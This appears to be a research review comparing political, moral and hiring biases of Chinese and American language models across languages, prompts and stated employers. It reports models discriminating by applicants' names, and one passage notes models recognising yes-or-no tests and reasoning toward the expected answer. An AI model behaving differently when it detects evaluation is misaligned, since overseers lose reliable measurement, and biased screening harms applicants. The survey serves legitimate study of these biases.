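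"Distrust" may be the wrong word for this. DeepSeek's explanation for the zero was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. Germani and Spitale suggest that the models assume people share their government's views, and mark a statement down if it doesn't fit its author. Several other results support this:

- Grok gave a statement in favour of universal public healthcare 95 percent when "a person" had written it, but zero when the author was American, because it did not fit the American system.
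- On Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with Chinese authors than when no author was named, and slightly less with American ones.
- On the environment, there was no visible penalty for Chinese authors.
- Within international relations, DeepSeek's penalty was largest for statements that Grok had written, and Grok's statements on Taiwan included arguments for independence.

This explanation has not been tested on statements that defend Beijing's positions. If it is right, naming a Chinese author should raise the ratings of those statements, whereas a general prejudice against Chinese people would lower them too. Either way, a model grading a Chinese dissident's essay gives it a lower mark because of the author's nationality.

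Germani and Spitale also conclude from the high agreement without named authors that fears of "AI nationalism" are premature. This conclusion goes too far, because the models wrote the statements when asked for "the right position", which invites moderate views that most readers would accept, and they were not asked to rate the opposite views. Taiwan was the exception to the high agreement. With no author named, DeepSeek's average agreement was 92 percent with its own statements on Taiwan's sovereignty and 56 percent with Grok's. When told that it had written one of Grok's pro-independence statements, DeepSeek lowered its rating from 50 percent to zero because the statement contradicted the One-China policy. This is much closer to what the censorship studies found.

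### Moral judgements about bribes and taxes

Some moral questions involve the state, so they fall between personal topics such as sexual morality and political ones such as Taiwan. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) asked six models, in nine languages, to rate how acceptable various acts were from 1 to 5. Some scenarios depended on whether public institutions work properly, such as paying an official for a permit, evading tax or reporting wrongdoing at work. The control scenarios were private, such as deceiving a friend.

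Powdthavee compared DeepSeek-V3, the only Chinese model, with Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok. He planned this comparison in advance but labelled it exploratory, so it can suggest a pattern but not confirm one. In his second and main study, DeepSeek was stricter than the four Western models on institutional scenarios in Mandarin. A randomly chosen DeepSeek rating was lower than a randomly chosen Western one about 58 percent of the time, counting ties as half. In English the figure was 52 percent. DeepSeek and the Western models did not differ significantly on private dilemmas in Mandarin.

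The first study gives a less tidy picture:

| Average acceptability, first study | DeepSeek | Western models |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional scenarios, Mandarin | 2.36 | 2.84 |
| Private dilemmas, Mandarin | 2.12 | 1.79 |
| Institutional scenarios, English | 2.71 | 2.94 |

Here DeepSeek was also clearly *more* lenient than the Western models about private dilemmas in Mandarin. Powdthavee attributes the change to different scenarios and model versions. Only the strictness about institutions appeared in both studies. That finding is less certain than the statistics suggest, because DeepSeek's 600 ratings in the second study are repeated answers to 30 scenarios.

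Powdthavee suspects that political moderation is the cause, since bribery and civil disobedience are close to subjects that Chinese models censor. The larger effect in Mandarin fits this explanation, but he did not test it, and a model that disapproves of bribery is not obviously censoring anything. DeepSeek may instead have learned stricter attitudes to rule-breaking from Chinese text.

### Possible causes of the American leaning

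The questionnaires themselves may create the leaning, because models have answering habits that have nothing to do with values. In *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, for instance, Llama 3.1 chose the option labelled B in 77 percent of cases. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that the same models produced different moral profiles when they answered a moral foundations questionnaire in different languages, and it does not treat the answers as direct evidence of a model's moral outlook.

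Such problems, together with the arbitrary constants, could account for much of what Luther and Brown found, but they explain Haslett and colleagues' results less convincingly. A preference for a particular number would affect every question alike, and standardising removes most of that effect. There is also no obvious reason why such a preference would make models agree with Americans about homosexuality and corporal punishment in particular. Still, a model may rate casual sex as Americans do in a questionnaire and give quite different advice to a user who asks about it.

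Another explanation is that Chinese and American models train on much of the same text. Haslett and colleagues cite estimates that about half of the text on the web is in English, so Chinese developers probably train on a great deal of English text. The models' answers move slightly closer to those of Chinese respondents when the prompt is in Chinese, which suggests that the language of the training text matters somewhat. But this evidence is indirect, because the companies keep their training data secret and none of these studies gave the questionnaires to base models.

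Post-training could have the same effect if developers everywhere want similar assistants. Haslett and colleagues note that developers commonly train models to be "helpful, honest, and harmless", and avoiding harm is nearly the same as care, the foundation that accounts for the largest part of the gap. This explains the moral foundations results well, but it explains the results on casual sex or divorce less well, unless the people who write the training examples also decide what counts as harm.

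The most disputed explanation is that Chinese companies trained their models on the answers of American ones. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) tried to get models to give inconsistent answers about who had made them. GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave the most suspicious answers, and Qwen-Max often mentioned Claude. A model could also pick up such answers from chatbot conversations posted online.

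Newer Chinese models resemble American ones in style. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to name the developer behind a text. The models usually mistook Kimi K3's writing for Claude's and the writing of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT's. The researchers suggest that distillation may be the reason. But a model can copy another's style without its opinions, and none of this work measured values.

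Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports a joint advisory by the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies have extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models since 2024. According to a commentary published by Fudan University, Anthropic had already accused three Chinese laboratories in February 2026 of using fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

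Values could plausibly spread this way, since Naseh and colleagues needed only ten of R1's censored answers to make another model censor most questions about Taiwan. But the dates don't fit very well. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the advisory dates DeepSeek's campaigns from late 2024, Moonshot's from mid-2025 and Alibaba's to late 2025. Of the ten Chinese models that Haslett and colleagues tested, only DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 came out late enough to have benefited. Baichuan 2 and Yi-34B are from 2023, and the advisory doesn't name their developers, yet both models also answered more like Americans. Unreported copying before 2024 might explain that, but so might English web text and similar post-training.

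## Race and sex in hiring decisions, and the employer named in the prompt

Germani and Spitale found that models rated identical texts lower when told that the author was Chinese. Models that sort job applications could be biased in a similar way, because the name on a résumé suggests the applicant's sex and often their race. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) showed that models which looked even-handed in a plain test favoured Black applicants over White ones, and women over men, by up to 12 percentage points when the prompt described a real company.

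### Adding a real company to the prompt

The researchers took 111 real résumés from information technology and changed only the names, to signal race and sex. They told each model to act as a screening agent and asked it whether to interview the applicant. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, three of Google's open-weight Gemma models and France's Mistral Small 24B. Every prompt also included one of four instructions not to discriminate, and the results are averages over the four.

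In the plain version, the racial gap was close to zero for the commercial models and at most about 2 points for the open-weight ones. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini accepted Black applicants 6 to 9 points more often than White ones. Mistral's gap grew the most, from 2 points to 11. The gaps between women and men followed the same pattern but were generally smaller.

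These figures come from models that answered only yes or no. When the three commercial models had to reason before answering, the gap disappeared, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in the top 10 percent. For this test the researchers used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. A strict limit may leave more applicants near the cutoff, where a slight preference can decide the outcome.

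The bias stayed about the same size when the researchers removed every phrase in the text from Meta's careers page that a model might take as a hint to favour minorities, such as "people from all backgrounds". It also went in the same direction for General Motors and Palantir. Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the bias. On 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

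Since instructions didn't work reliably, Karvonen and Marks edited the open-weight models' activations. They compared a model's average activations on texts about, say, Black and White people. The difference between the averages gives a direction, u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups along it. While the model reads a résumé, the edit moves every activation to that midpoint:

new activations = old activations − (position along u − b) × u

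If the two groups average 2 and 6 along u, then b is 4, and the edit sets both Black and White applicants to 4, so the model can no longer use this direction to distinguish them. The edit cut the gap to below 2.5 points in every test, even when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. It requires access to the weights, so an employer that uses GPT-4o through an API can't apply it.

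The results don't show the effect of the company's name alone, because the researchers added the name together with the company's location and text about its culture. The experiment also covered only three companies, all American.

### Chinese models on American job postings

Mistral's result shows that the effect isn't confined to American models, but Karvonen and Marks tested none from China or Russia. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models, three of them Chinese, on 6,007 entry-level job postings from large American companies. Each prompt gave the real company's name, the job title, the location and one applicant's profile, and the model decided whether to offer the applicant a phone interview. Each model was tested on about 24,000 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or White. A second test compared male and female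 names in about 48,000 pairs.

The table shows how many points more often each model accepted Black applicants than White ones, and women than men. A minus sign means the model favoured White applicants or men. Figures in parentheses are not statistically significant.

| Model | Origin | Lead for Black applicants | Lead for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | China | 1.04 | 2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | China | 1.04 | 0.63 |
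| GLM-5.1 | China | 1.60 | 0.67 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | United States | −2.12 | −1.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 0.61 | 1.85 |
| GPT-oss-120b | United States | (0.16) | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | United States | (0.14) | (−0.11) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | United States | (0.35) | 5.80 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | United States | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | United States | 3.01 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | United States | (0.16) | 0.53 |
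| Gemini-2.5-flash | United States | 0.37 | (0.03) |
| Gemma-4-31B | United States | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | United States | 0.40 | no result |

All three Chinese models favoured Black applicants and women, as did most of the American ones. Without GPT-3.5, the average lead for women is 1.1 points in both groups. The average lead for Black applicants is 1.2 points for the Chinese models and 0.7 for the American ones, and only Llama-3.1-8B had a larger lead than any of the Chinese models. These results don't support the idea that only American models lean this way.

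The gaps are small. DeepSeek gave both members of a pair the same answer 91 percent of the time. For comparison, human employers favoured White names by about 1.6 points in the field experiment that Gao and colleagues copied.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the bias has reversed between generations of models, but this trend depends on GPT-3.5, their only model from 2023. GPT-oss accepted 13 percent of applicants in the race test and 45 percent in the sex test, although the prompt was supposed to be the same. This difference is unexplained, so comparing a model's race and sex gaps is risky. More importantly for the question about employers, every prompt named a company, so the audit can't show whether company details caused the lean in DeepSeek, Qwen or GLM.

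### Choosing between two applicants

The bias looks larger when a model has to choose between two candidates. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. He then swapped the names and asked again. The test used 700 job descriptions covering 70 professions, and the models included DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

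The models chose the woman 56.9 percent of the time. Every one of the 22 had a statistically significant preference for women, including both DeepSeek models. Because each pair appeared twice, we can turn this into a more concrete number. Let F be the share of pairs in which the woman's name won both times, and M the share in which the man's name did. In the remaining pairs each name won once, so:

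share of choices for women = F + ½ (1 − F − M) = ½ + ½ (F − M)

At 56.9 percent, F − M is 13.8 percentage points. Pairs in which the woman's name won regardless of which CV it was on therefore outnumbered those in which the man's name did by about one-seventh of all pairs.

The order of the CVs mattered more than the names. The models chose the first CV 63.5 percent of the time, which suggests that they didn't compare qualifications carefully. Swapping the names cancels out this effect in the figures for sex, but an employer who shows a model each pair only once would still get choices skewed toward the first CV.

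When the models rated the same CVs one at a time, the preference almost vanished. *The Strange Behavior of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Rozado, 2025) reports average ratings of 8.65 out of 10 for women and 8.61 for men, with no significant difference for any single model. A preference can therefore decide many close head-to-head choices and barely affect the ratings. Rozado's 13.8 points and the 2.12 points for DeepSeek in the audit of American postings also measure different things, so the larger number doesn't show that Rozado's models were more biased.

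### Hobbies and languages instead of names

All these results depend on names. Many employers remove names before screening, but a résumé still lists languages, clubs and hobbies. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on résumés that differed only in these details, all for jobs in Singapore. For example, a Chinese man's résumé might list Mandarin and a robotics club, while a Malay woman's might list Malay and henna art. The study used 40 versions of each of 100 résumés, covering four ethnic groups and both sexes.

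Each model compared every version with a copy that had no such details, and separately scored all the versions from 1 to 100. The table gives each model's average gap between the best- and worst-treated of the eight groups. The gap is the difference in how often the two groups won their comparisons or, for the scores, how often they got the top mark for their job.

| Developer | Gap in percentage points |
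|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3-8B 3.5, Qwen3-14B 3.9, Qwen3-235B 7.8 |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 4.1, V3.1 4.8 |
| Mistral | Small 3.2 4.3 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick 3.1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 6.3, GPT-5-mini 6.9, GPT-4.1-mini 7.2 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 7.5, Gemini 3 Flash 7.5, Gemini 3 Pro 10.1, Gemma 3 12B 12.0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 9.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 10.9 |
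| xAI | Grok 4 Fast 9.5 |

The five Chinese models average 4.8 points and the twelve American ones 7.8. This doesn't show that the Chinese models are fairer.

Some of the gaps are small because the model gives few top marks to any group. Qwen3-8B, for example, gave a typical résumé the top mark for its job only about 11 percent of the time, which leaves little room for groups to differ. Models from the same developer vary widely, and Tan and colleagues found no clear pattern by model family.

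The models largely favoured the same applicants. Chinese men usually came first, Chinese and White applicants ranked above Malay and Indian ones, and men scored above women in all four ethnic groups. In occupations with a balance of men and women, 15 of the 18 models ranked Chinese men highest, including at least ten models that were not Chinese. In a smaller test of four models, the applicants differed only in the languages listed. All four models chose the Mandarin speaker most often, and the gap was largest for GPT-5-mini, an American model (13.3 points).

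Some of this could reflect skills useful in the jobs rather than prejudice. A robotics club may suggest technical skill, and Mandarin is useful in Singapore even when an advertisement doesn't ask for it. But models that favour women's names can evidently favour men when hobbies indicate the candidate's sex, so "pro-female" describes their response to names more than a consistent preference for women.

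### Japanese and Chinese job applications

All of the tests above used English prompts. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) used Japanese prompts that named invented Japanese employers, such as Tokyo Capital. Five models scored 60 résumés on a scale of 1 to 10. Each résumé was in the standard Japanese format and was tested under twelve men's and twelve women's names. On average, a woman's name raised the score by 0.162 points.

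To compare models, the researchers divided the average difference between the woman's and the man's score by how much that difference varied from pair to pair:

d_z = average difference / standard deviation of the differences

| Model | Origin | d_z in favour of women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 0.383 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 0.343 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | United States | 0.310 |
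| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 0.153 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | United States | 0.072 (not significant) |

All five models leaned towards women, though Llama's lean could be chance. The d_z is the average lead divided by the standard deviation, so a model with more erratic scores gets a lower d_z for the same average lead. A lead of 0.2 points gives a d_z of 0.4 if the standard deviation is 0.5, and about 0.15 if it is 1.3. DeepSeek may therefore have given women more than half the advantage GPT-4o did, even though its d_z is well under half of GPT-4o's. The table is also poor evidence of a difference between Chinese and American models, because Llama, an American model, had the lowest d_z.

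An instruction to ignore the applicant's name and sex made no significant difference overall, which agrees with what Karvonen and Marks found in English. However, Claude had converted the Japanese résumés from American ones, and they kept the American career histories.

*DeepSeek in China*, a paper from the 59th Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences, reports the opposite result for DeepSeek in Chinese recruitment. Women received lower predicted scores, as did applicants aged 35 and above. The paper links both results to existing inequalities in China's labour market.

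DeepSeek appeared to favour women at Japanese and American companies and men at Chinese ones, but differences in the studies' methods may have contributed to this contrast. The Japanese study compared the same résumé under two names, whereas *DeepSeek in China* used regression and other statistical techniques to estimate how much demographic and job-related factors influenced the scores. Regression can only allow for differences that the researchers have measured. If women's applications differed from men's in some other way, the estimated effect of sex could reflect that difference instead.

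The direction of DeepSeek's bias can also change without any change of language. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including DeepSeek, by having them estimate salaries for 2,484 English résumés in male and female versions. All five gave the man estimates 1 to 3 percent higher, whether they acted as an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. Part of the gap came from the adjectives, such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. When both versions had the same adjectives, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimates of three of the four models retested as ordinary recruiters, but only one of the four as senior experts.

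The wording of a job advertisement can also affect how models score applicants. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested six small models, including Qwen3-8B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Across the six, competitive language in an advertisement lowered women's scores, and phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered those of non-White applicants. The prompts stated each applicant's sex or race, which may have produced larger effects than names would have. So the task, the advertisement or the applicants could explain why DeepSeek's results differ between Japan and China, even if the prompt language and the employer's country had no effect.

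### Is the model imitating the employer?

One hypothesis is that company details matter because models imitate the employer named in the prompt. When a prompt names Meta, a model may produce the decisions it predicts a screening system at Meta would make. A plain prompt gives it no company to imitate, so it would default to the neutral manner it learned in post-training.

This fits the finding that the bias survived when Karvonen and Marks deleted the diversity phrases, since the prompt still named Meta. It also fits Kitahara and Yamaguchi's results, in which models scored non-White applicants lower when the advertisement hinted that the employer wanted people who fit in. But human employers in the field experiment favoured White applicants, so the models would have to be imitating American companies' public image rather than their actual hiring. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why the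 demand for the top 10 percent brought the bias back. A simpler possible explanation is that any long, realistic prompt might weaken the effect of an instruction not to discriminate.

Naming a Chinese, Russian or Indian company in the prompt would be a good test. If a model associates these companies with different screening practices from Meta's, the size or direction of the bias should change. Researchers have varied the employer's nationality in tests of political answers and of code, but no published study appears to have done so for race and sex in hiring.

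Such an experiment could work as follows:

- **Models:** at least two each from the United States and China, plus Mistral and the open-weight GigaChat.
- **Languages:** English, Chinese, Russian and Hindi, with every employer tested in every language.
- **Employers:** two real companies from each country in the same industry, such as Meta and Google, Tencent and Alibaba, Yandex and VK, and Infosys and Wipro. Controls would include an invented company from each country, no company at all, and no company but an equally long passage of irrelevant text.
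- **Applicants:** identical résumés under men's and women's names, each seen by every employer.

The culture text should be the same for every company, with only the name changed, because real careers pages differ in more than nationality. The job's location needs to vary separately, since a model may treat Tencent's office in California differently from its headquarters in Shenzhen. The researchers should also adjust the prompts so that each model accepts a similar share of applicants, because a model that accepts 95 percent of them has little room to show a gap.

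Sex bias is the easiest to compare across countries. Black and White American names would be unusual at a company in Moscow, so tests of ethnicity also need local groups, such as Han and Uyghur applicants in China, or ethnic Russians and Central Asians in Russia. In India, names can also signal caste and region. *Invisible Filters* (2025) varied both, along with sex, in interview transcripts that GPT-4o scored. It also found that GPT-4o and Gemini scored anonymised Indian transcripts below British ones, which is a good reason to change only the name on an application.

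| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The bias changes with the company's country, in every language | Models imitate the screening they expect from the employer |
| Real and invented companies from one country have the same effect | The model responds to nationality, not to what it knows about a company |
| The bias changes with the language but not the company | The text in each language matters more than the employer |
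| Chinese and American models differ with the same company and language | Model origin matters |
| Irrelevant text has the same effect as company details | Longer prompts weaken the instruction not to discriminate |

More than one of these could be true, so the experiment has to test every employer in every language. If a model treats the two members of a pair differently 9 percent of the time, as DeepSeek did in the audit of American postings, the experiment would need about 3,600 independent pairs per employer to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two companies.

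## Answers about China when the model is told which country it works in

Ozerov tested whether an employer's nationality changes a model's political answers. In his study, which the model-testing company Vals AI published in October 2026, Chinese, American and other models answered hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China in their own words. They answered in English, Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese, Russian and Spanish. In one part of the study, a system prompt told the model that it worked inside a company in a particular country. No one seems to have tested whether an employer's nationality also changes a model's hiring decisions.

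### A scale from −1 to +1

The questions asked for facts, opinions or judgements about what is right. An answer shows a "pro-China lean" if it agrees with official positions, describes the Chinese government positively by Western liberal-democratic standards, or favours government authority on a question of values. Scores run from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China), and mixed answers count as zero.

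Refusals are harder to place, so Ozerov's charts let the reader count them as zero, count them as +1 or leave them out. Suppose a model gives 30 pro-China answers, 20 critical ones and 10 mixed ones, and refuses the other 40 of 100 questions:

| Treatment of refusals | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count as zero | (30 − 20) / 100 | +0.10 |
| Leave out | (30 − 20) / 60 | +0.17 |
| Count as +1 | (30 + 40 − 20) / 100 | +0.50 |

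Counting a refusal as +1 makes sense if silence suits the Chinese government. But it would also make an American model that avoids political opinions in general look pro-China. In *Model Audit*, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost slightly more questions to refusals than DeepSeek V4 Pro did.

### Criticism and official positions

How refusals are treated matters most for DeepSeek's latest model, which refused often. Other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed official positions, but they sometimes criticised the government. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and added that the United Nations, journalists and academic researchers had documented the violations extensively.

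Ozerov's main chart lists 25 models, apparently from most to least pro-China. If so, a model's country is a useful but imperfect guide to how pro-China it is. The first six models are Chinese, starting with DeepSeek R1, but South Korea's Solar Pro 4 comes next, ahead of four other Chinese models. China's MiMo V2.6 Pro comes after three American models, and Grok 4.7 is last.

Some developers have retrained Qwen models to reduce the lean. Ozerov found that this worked in part, though the original lean could still appear. He also gave models ordinary tasks that only touched on politics, and some, including OpenAI's most recent image model, inserted official terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. Users probably won't check a picture or a form for bias, as they might an answer about Taiwan's status.

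### Larger language gaps in Chinese models

Most of the models, Chinese and American, answered more favourably in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, which agrees with what Waight and colleagues found. The differences between languages were much larger in the Chinese models.

The two measures can disagree, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with *Model Audit*, where judges preferred DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese-prompted answers only 59 percent of the time. Suppose an American model is always critical, but slightly milder in Chinese on every question. Its Chinese answers win every comparison, yet its score on Ozerov's scale stays at −1. Suppose a Chinese model switches from critical to favourable in Chinese on one question in five and is equally favourable in both languages on the rest. Its Chinese answers win only 60 percent of comparisons, counting ties as half,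 but its score rises by 0.4.

Ozerov found a small but consistent difference between the two Chinese scripts, with slightly more pro-China answers in Simplified. The difference was much larger in multiple-choice tests. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026) had Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, an American model, answer yes or no to the statement that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. The two Chinese versions used the same words, but the probability of "yes" was 91 percent in Simplified characters and 6 percent in Traditional ones. In English it was 3 percent.

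The effect of script also depends on the subject. On Ko's scale, which runs from −1 for Beijing's position to +1 for Taiwan's, Bolt's scores in the two scripts differed by 0.53 on Taiwan's sovereignty but only 0.13 on the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. The scores hardly differed on comparable statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea, so Bolt doesn't simply do worse in Simplified Chinese. A study that averages over many subjects, as Ozerov's does, could therefore find a small script effect even if the effect on Taiwan is large.

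### Yes-or-no answers and coding agents

Requiring a yes or no changed Ozerov's results, sometimes substantially. The models' written reasoning also showed much more awareness of being tested, and included attempts to work out the expected answer. A yes-or-no score may therefore partly measure how a model behaves when it recognizes a test. Some products, though, are normally used for short answers. "Decision models" such as Jev, which produce quick structured outputs for sorting and classification, assigned high probabilities to some pro-China positions.

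Ozerov also ran Chinese models inside two harnesses, which are programs that supply the tools and instructions a model needs to work as a coding agent. Refusals, endorsements of official positions and pro-China lean typically fell, though he doesn't establish why. A harness often adds long English instructions about software, which might make the model treat the user as a foreign developer, or might make the conversation less like the ones in which it learned to give official answers. Translating the instructions into Chinese would show how much their language matters.

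### A company in the United States, China, Russia or Taiwan

In the deployment test, the system prompt described the model as being for internal use at a company in the United States, mainland China, Russia or Taiwan, or at a company with no stated location. A baseline omitted this information. The models included GPT-6 Luna, Grok 4.7, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3.

Some models answered more favourably towards China when the company was in mainland China than when it was in the United States. Placing the company in the United States generally reduced the pro-China lean. For the other models, a Chinese company may have had much the same effect as an American one. If so, part of the reduction could come from mentioning any company, which is why the test needs the unnamed company.

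Russia and Taiwan are useful controls too. If a model favours China as much when told it works for a Russian company as for a Chinese one, it may associate both countries with authoritarian government rather than adapt to the employer's country. Testing with a Taiwanese company would show whether the model responds to mainland China in particular or to Chinese-speaking places in general.

This instruction is much weaker than telling a model to be a "Chinese patriot". Salnikov and colleagues found that four models told to be one chose the Chinese view almost every time. Giving a company's location doesn't specify a loyalty or how to describe the country's government. It is closer to assigning a nationality, which slightly changed models' answers to values surveys.

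### Language as a clue to the user's location

Ozerov ran the deployment test because he suspected that models use the prompt language to infer which country's perspective they should answer from. A question in English would get an answer from an English-speaking country's perspective, and a question in Simplified Chinese would get one from mainland China's. He cites Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that models keep an internal estimate of user traits such as gender and education, and that changing this estimate substantially changed the answers.

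Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave four American and three Chinese models 60 short prompts about laws and public services, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", without naming a country. Each model received every prompt in English and Chinese under three conditions: no system prompt, an instruction to be helpful and concise, and an instruction to give only one answer. A bilingual annotator recorded which country's rules each of the 2,520 answers assumed, without knowing which model had written it.

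The table shows the percentage of answers that assumed American or Chinese rules. Telling the model to be helpful gave broadly similar results to using no system prompt.

| Models and prompt language | US rules, no system prompt | Chinese rules, no system prompt | US rules, one answer only | Chinese rules, one answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American, English | 29.2 | 0.4 | 69.6 | 0.8 |
| American, Chinese | 0.8 | 42.9 | 0.0 | 58.8 |
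| Chinese, English | 16.1 | 7.8 | 81.1 | 0.6 |
| Chinese, Chinese | 1.1 | 61.7 | 5.6 | 46.1 |

Most of the other answers compared several countries or stayed general. The main exception was that American models, when asked in English for a single answer, used a third country's rules 21.2 percent of the time.

Language affected which country's rules the models assumed far more than the models' origin did. Under all three conditions, all seven models assumed American rules more often in English and Chinese rules more often in Chinese. When they could give only one answer in English, the Chinese models assumed American rules more often than the American models did. In Chinese, they assumed Chinese rules more often than the American models did when there was no system prompt, but less often when they had to give one answer.

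A second person checked 150 of the labels and agreed with 83 percent of them, which is good enough for differences this large. Wang and Suresh caution that translation, or hidden instructions from the companies that run the models, could contribute to the result. Hidden instructions can't fully explain it, because the researchers found the same pattern in three of the models when they ran them on their own machines.

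A model can often reasonably assume that a question in Simplified Chinese is about China. But a Chinese student in Germany who asks about unemployment insurance could then get an explanation of China's system instead of Germany's. Wang and Suresh recommend that a model ask for the user's location or state which country its answer covers.

Similar guesses affect software advice. The website Amplifying gave coding models the same requests and code in English and Chinese and recorded which suppliers they recommended.

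| Model | Answers recommending a Chinese supplier, English | Answers recommending a Chinese supplier, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1% | 23.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 1% | 32.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.7% | 49.3% |

When a user asked in English which language model to build into an app, Kimi recommended Claude, from Anthropic, a competitor of Kimi's developer. When the question was in Chinese, it recommended DeepSeek. The Chinese answers also named more tools on average (2.1 against 1.5), which gave them more chances to include a Chinese supplier, but the difference is too small to explain increases this large.

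### A guess about the user or a habit from the text

Neither study shows that models reason about who the user is. English discussions of income tax often mention American agencies, so a model could mention them too without considering where the user lives. A model that assumes Chinese tax rules is filling in a country that the question left out. But "Does China violate human rights?" already names the country, so changing the answer means adopting a different view of the same facts.

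Ko offers evidence that training text alone could produce the script effect. In a sample of 740,000 Chinese web documents, 14.5 percent of the Simplified ones that mentioned Taiwan used terms typical of Beijing's position, compared with 3.9 percent of the Traditional ones. The sample is not the training data for Bolt or Qwen, and most of the documents contained no political terms of this kind. Still, a model trained on similar text could learn to associate Simplified characters with Beijing's position without inferring where the user lives.

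If language matters only as a clue to location, telling the model which country it works in should remove most of the language gap, but the gap should remain if the model reproduces its training text in each language. Ozerov's deployment charts let readers select the question language, so his data can be used to test the two explanations.

Ko came close to such a test with a modified Qwen model that no longer refused questions. Ko told the model in a four-sentence system prompt that it was assisting a user in Taiwan, and the gap between scripts on sovereignty fell from 0.35 to 0.02. But Ko also told it that Taiwan is a sovereign state and that it should not present Beijing's claims as fact, so the model may have followed those statements and ignored the user's location. Its scores were also above 0.9 in every language, which left little room for a gap. Repeating the test with only the sentence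 about the user would be more informative.

The language effect probably has more than one cause, since two other results count against treating language only as a clue to identity. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) assigned models five Argentine political identities and questioned them in English, Spanish and French. Answers still differed between languages. Qwen 2.5 showed no clear language effect without an identity, but it showed one between Spanish and English with two of the five identities. When *Poli-Bias* stated the user's nationality, models' analyses of international conflicts shifted only slightly overall. Both tests differ from Ozerov's, because the first assigned party loyalties, which don't specify a country of residence, and the second used hypothetical conflicts.

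### What a different reference point would change

Ozerov openly scores how favourable descriptions are from a Western liberal-democratic perspective. That makes the scores easier to interpret, but a score of zero doesn't mean that an answer is accurate. A true statement about China's high-speed railways could count as pro-China because it agrees with an official account. A model that supports strong government authority everywhere could also appear to favour China in particular.

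If a Chinese official scored the same answers, many that Ozerov counts as mixed might look hostile, and nearly every model would move towards the critical end of the scale. The differences between languages or employers would probably keep their direction as long as both scorers ranked the answers in much the same order. Their rankings might sometimes differ, because an answer that describes the Party's leadership of the courts is criticism by liberal standards, but an official might consider it praise.

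Ko found something similar after rewording the test statements to say "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" instead of "Taiwan" and to use the full name of the People's Republic. Each model's average moved towards Taiwan's position by 0.10 to 0.33. In Simplified Chinese, Bolt went from no clear position to siding with Taiwan. But both versions of Bolt still scored above both versions of Qwen in every script, and most of the gap between scripts remained. In this test, comparisons between models were more reliable than the position assigned to any one model.

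Automatic scoring can add bias. Ko applied keyword rules from earlier Taiwan benchmarks, including Ko's own, to the models' open answers. The rules marked 89 of the original Bolt's answers as failures, but 64 of those never asserted Beijing's position. Some only reported that Beijing claims Taiwan. Others denied the claim but were failed because "not part of the People's Republic of China" contains a forbidden phrase.

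Ko proposes using Taiwan's constitution as the reference for factual questions about Taiwan's status, but accepts that no reference is neutral. A suggestion that applies more widely is to publish the reference answers and report results on questions of fact separately from those on questions of value. On Ozerov's scale, a model that denies a documented killing and one that defends censorship as good policy can both count as pro-China, but only the first has made a factual error.

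## Code written for American, Chinese and dissident clients

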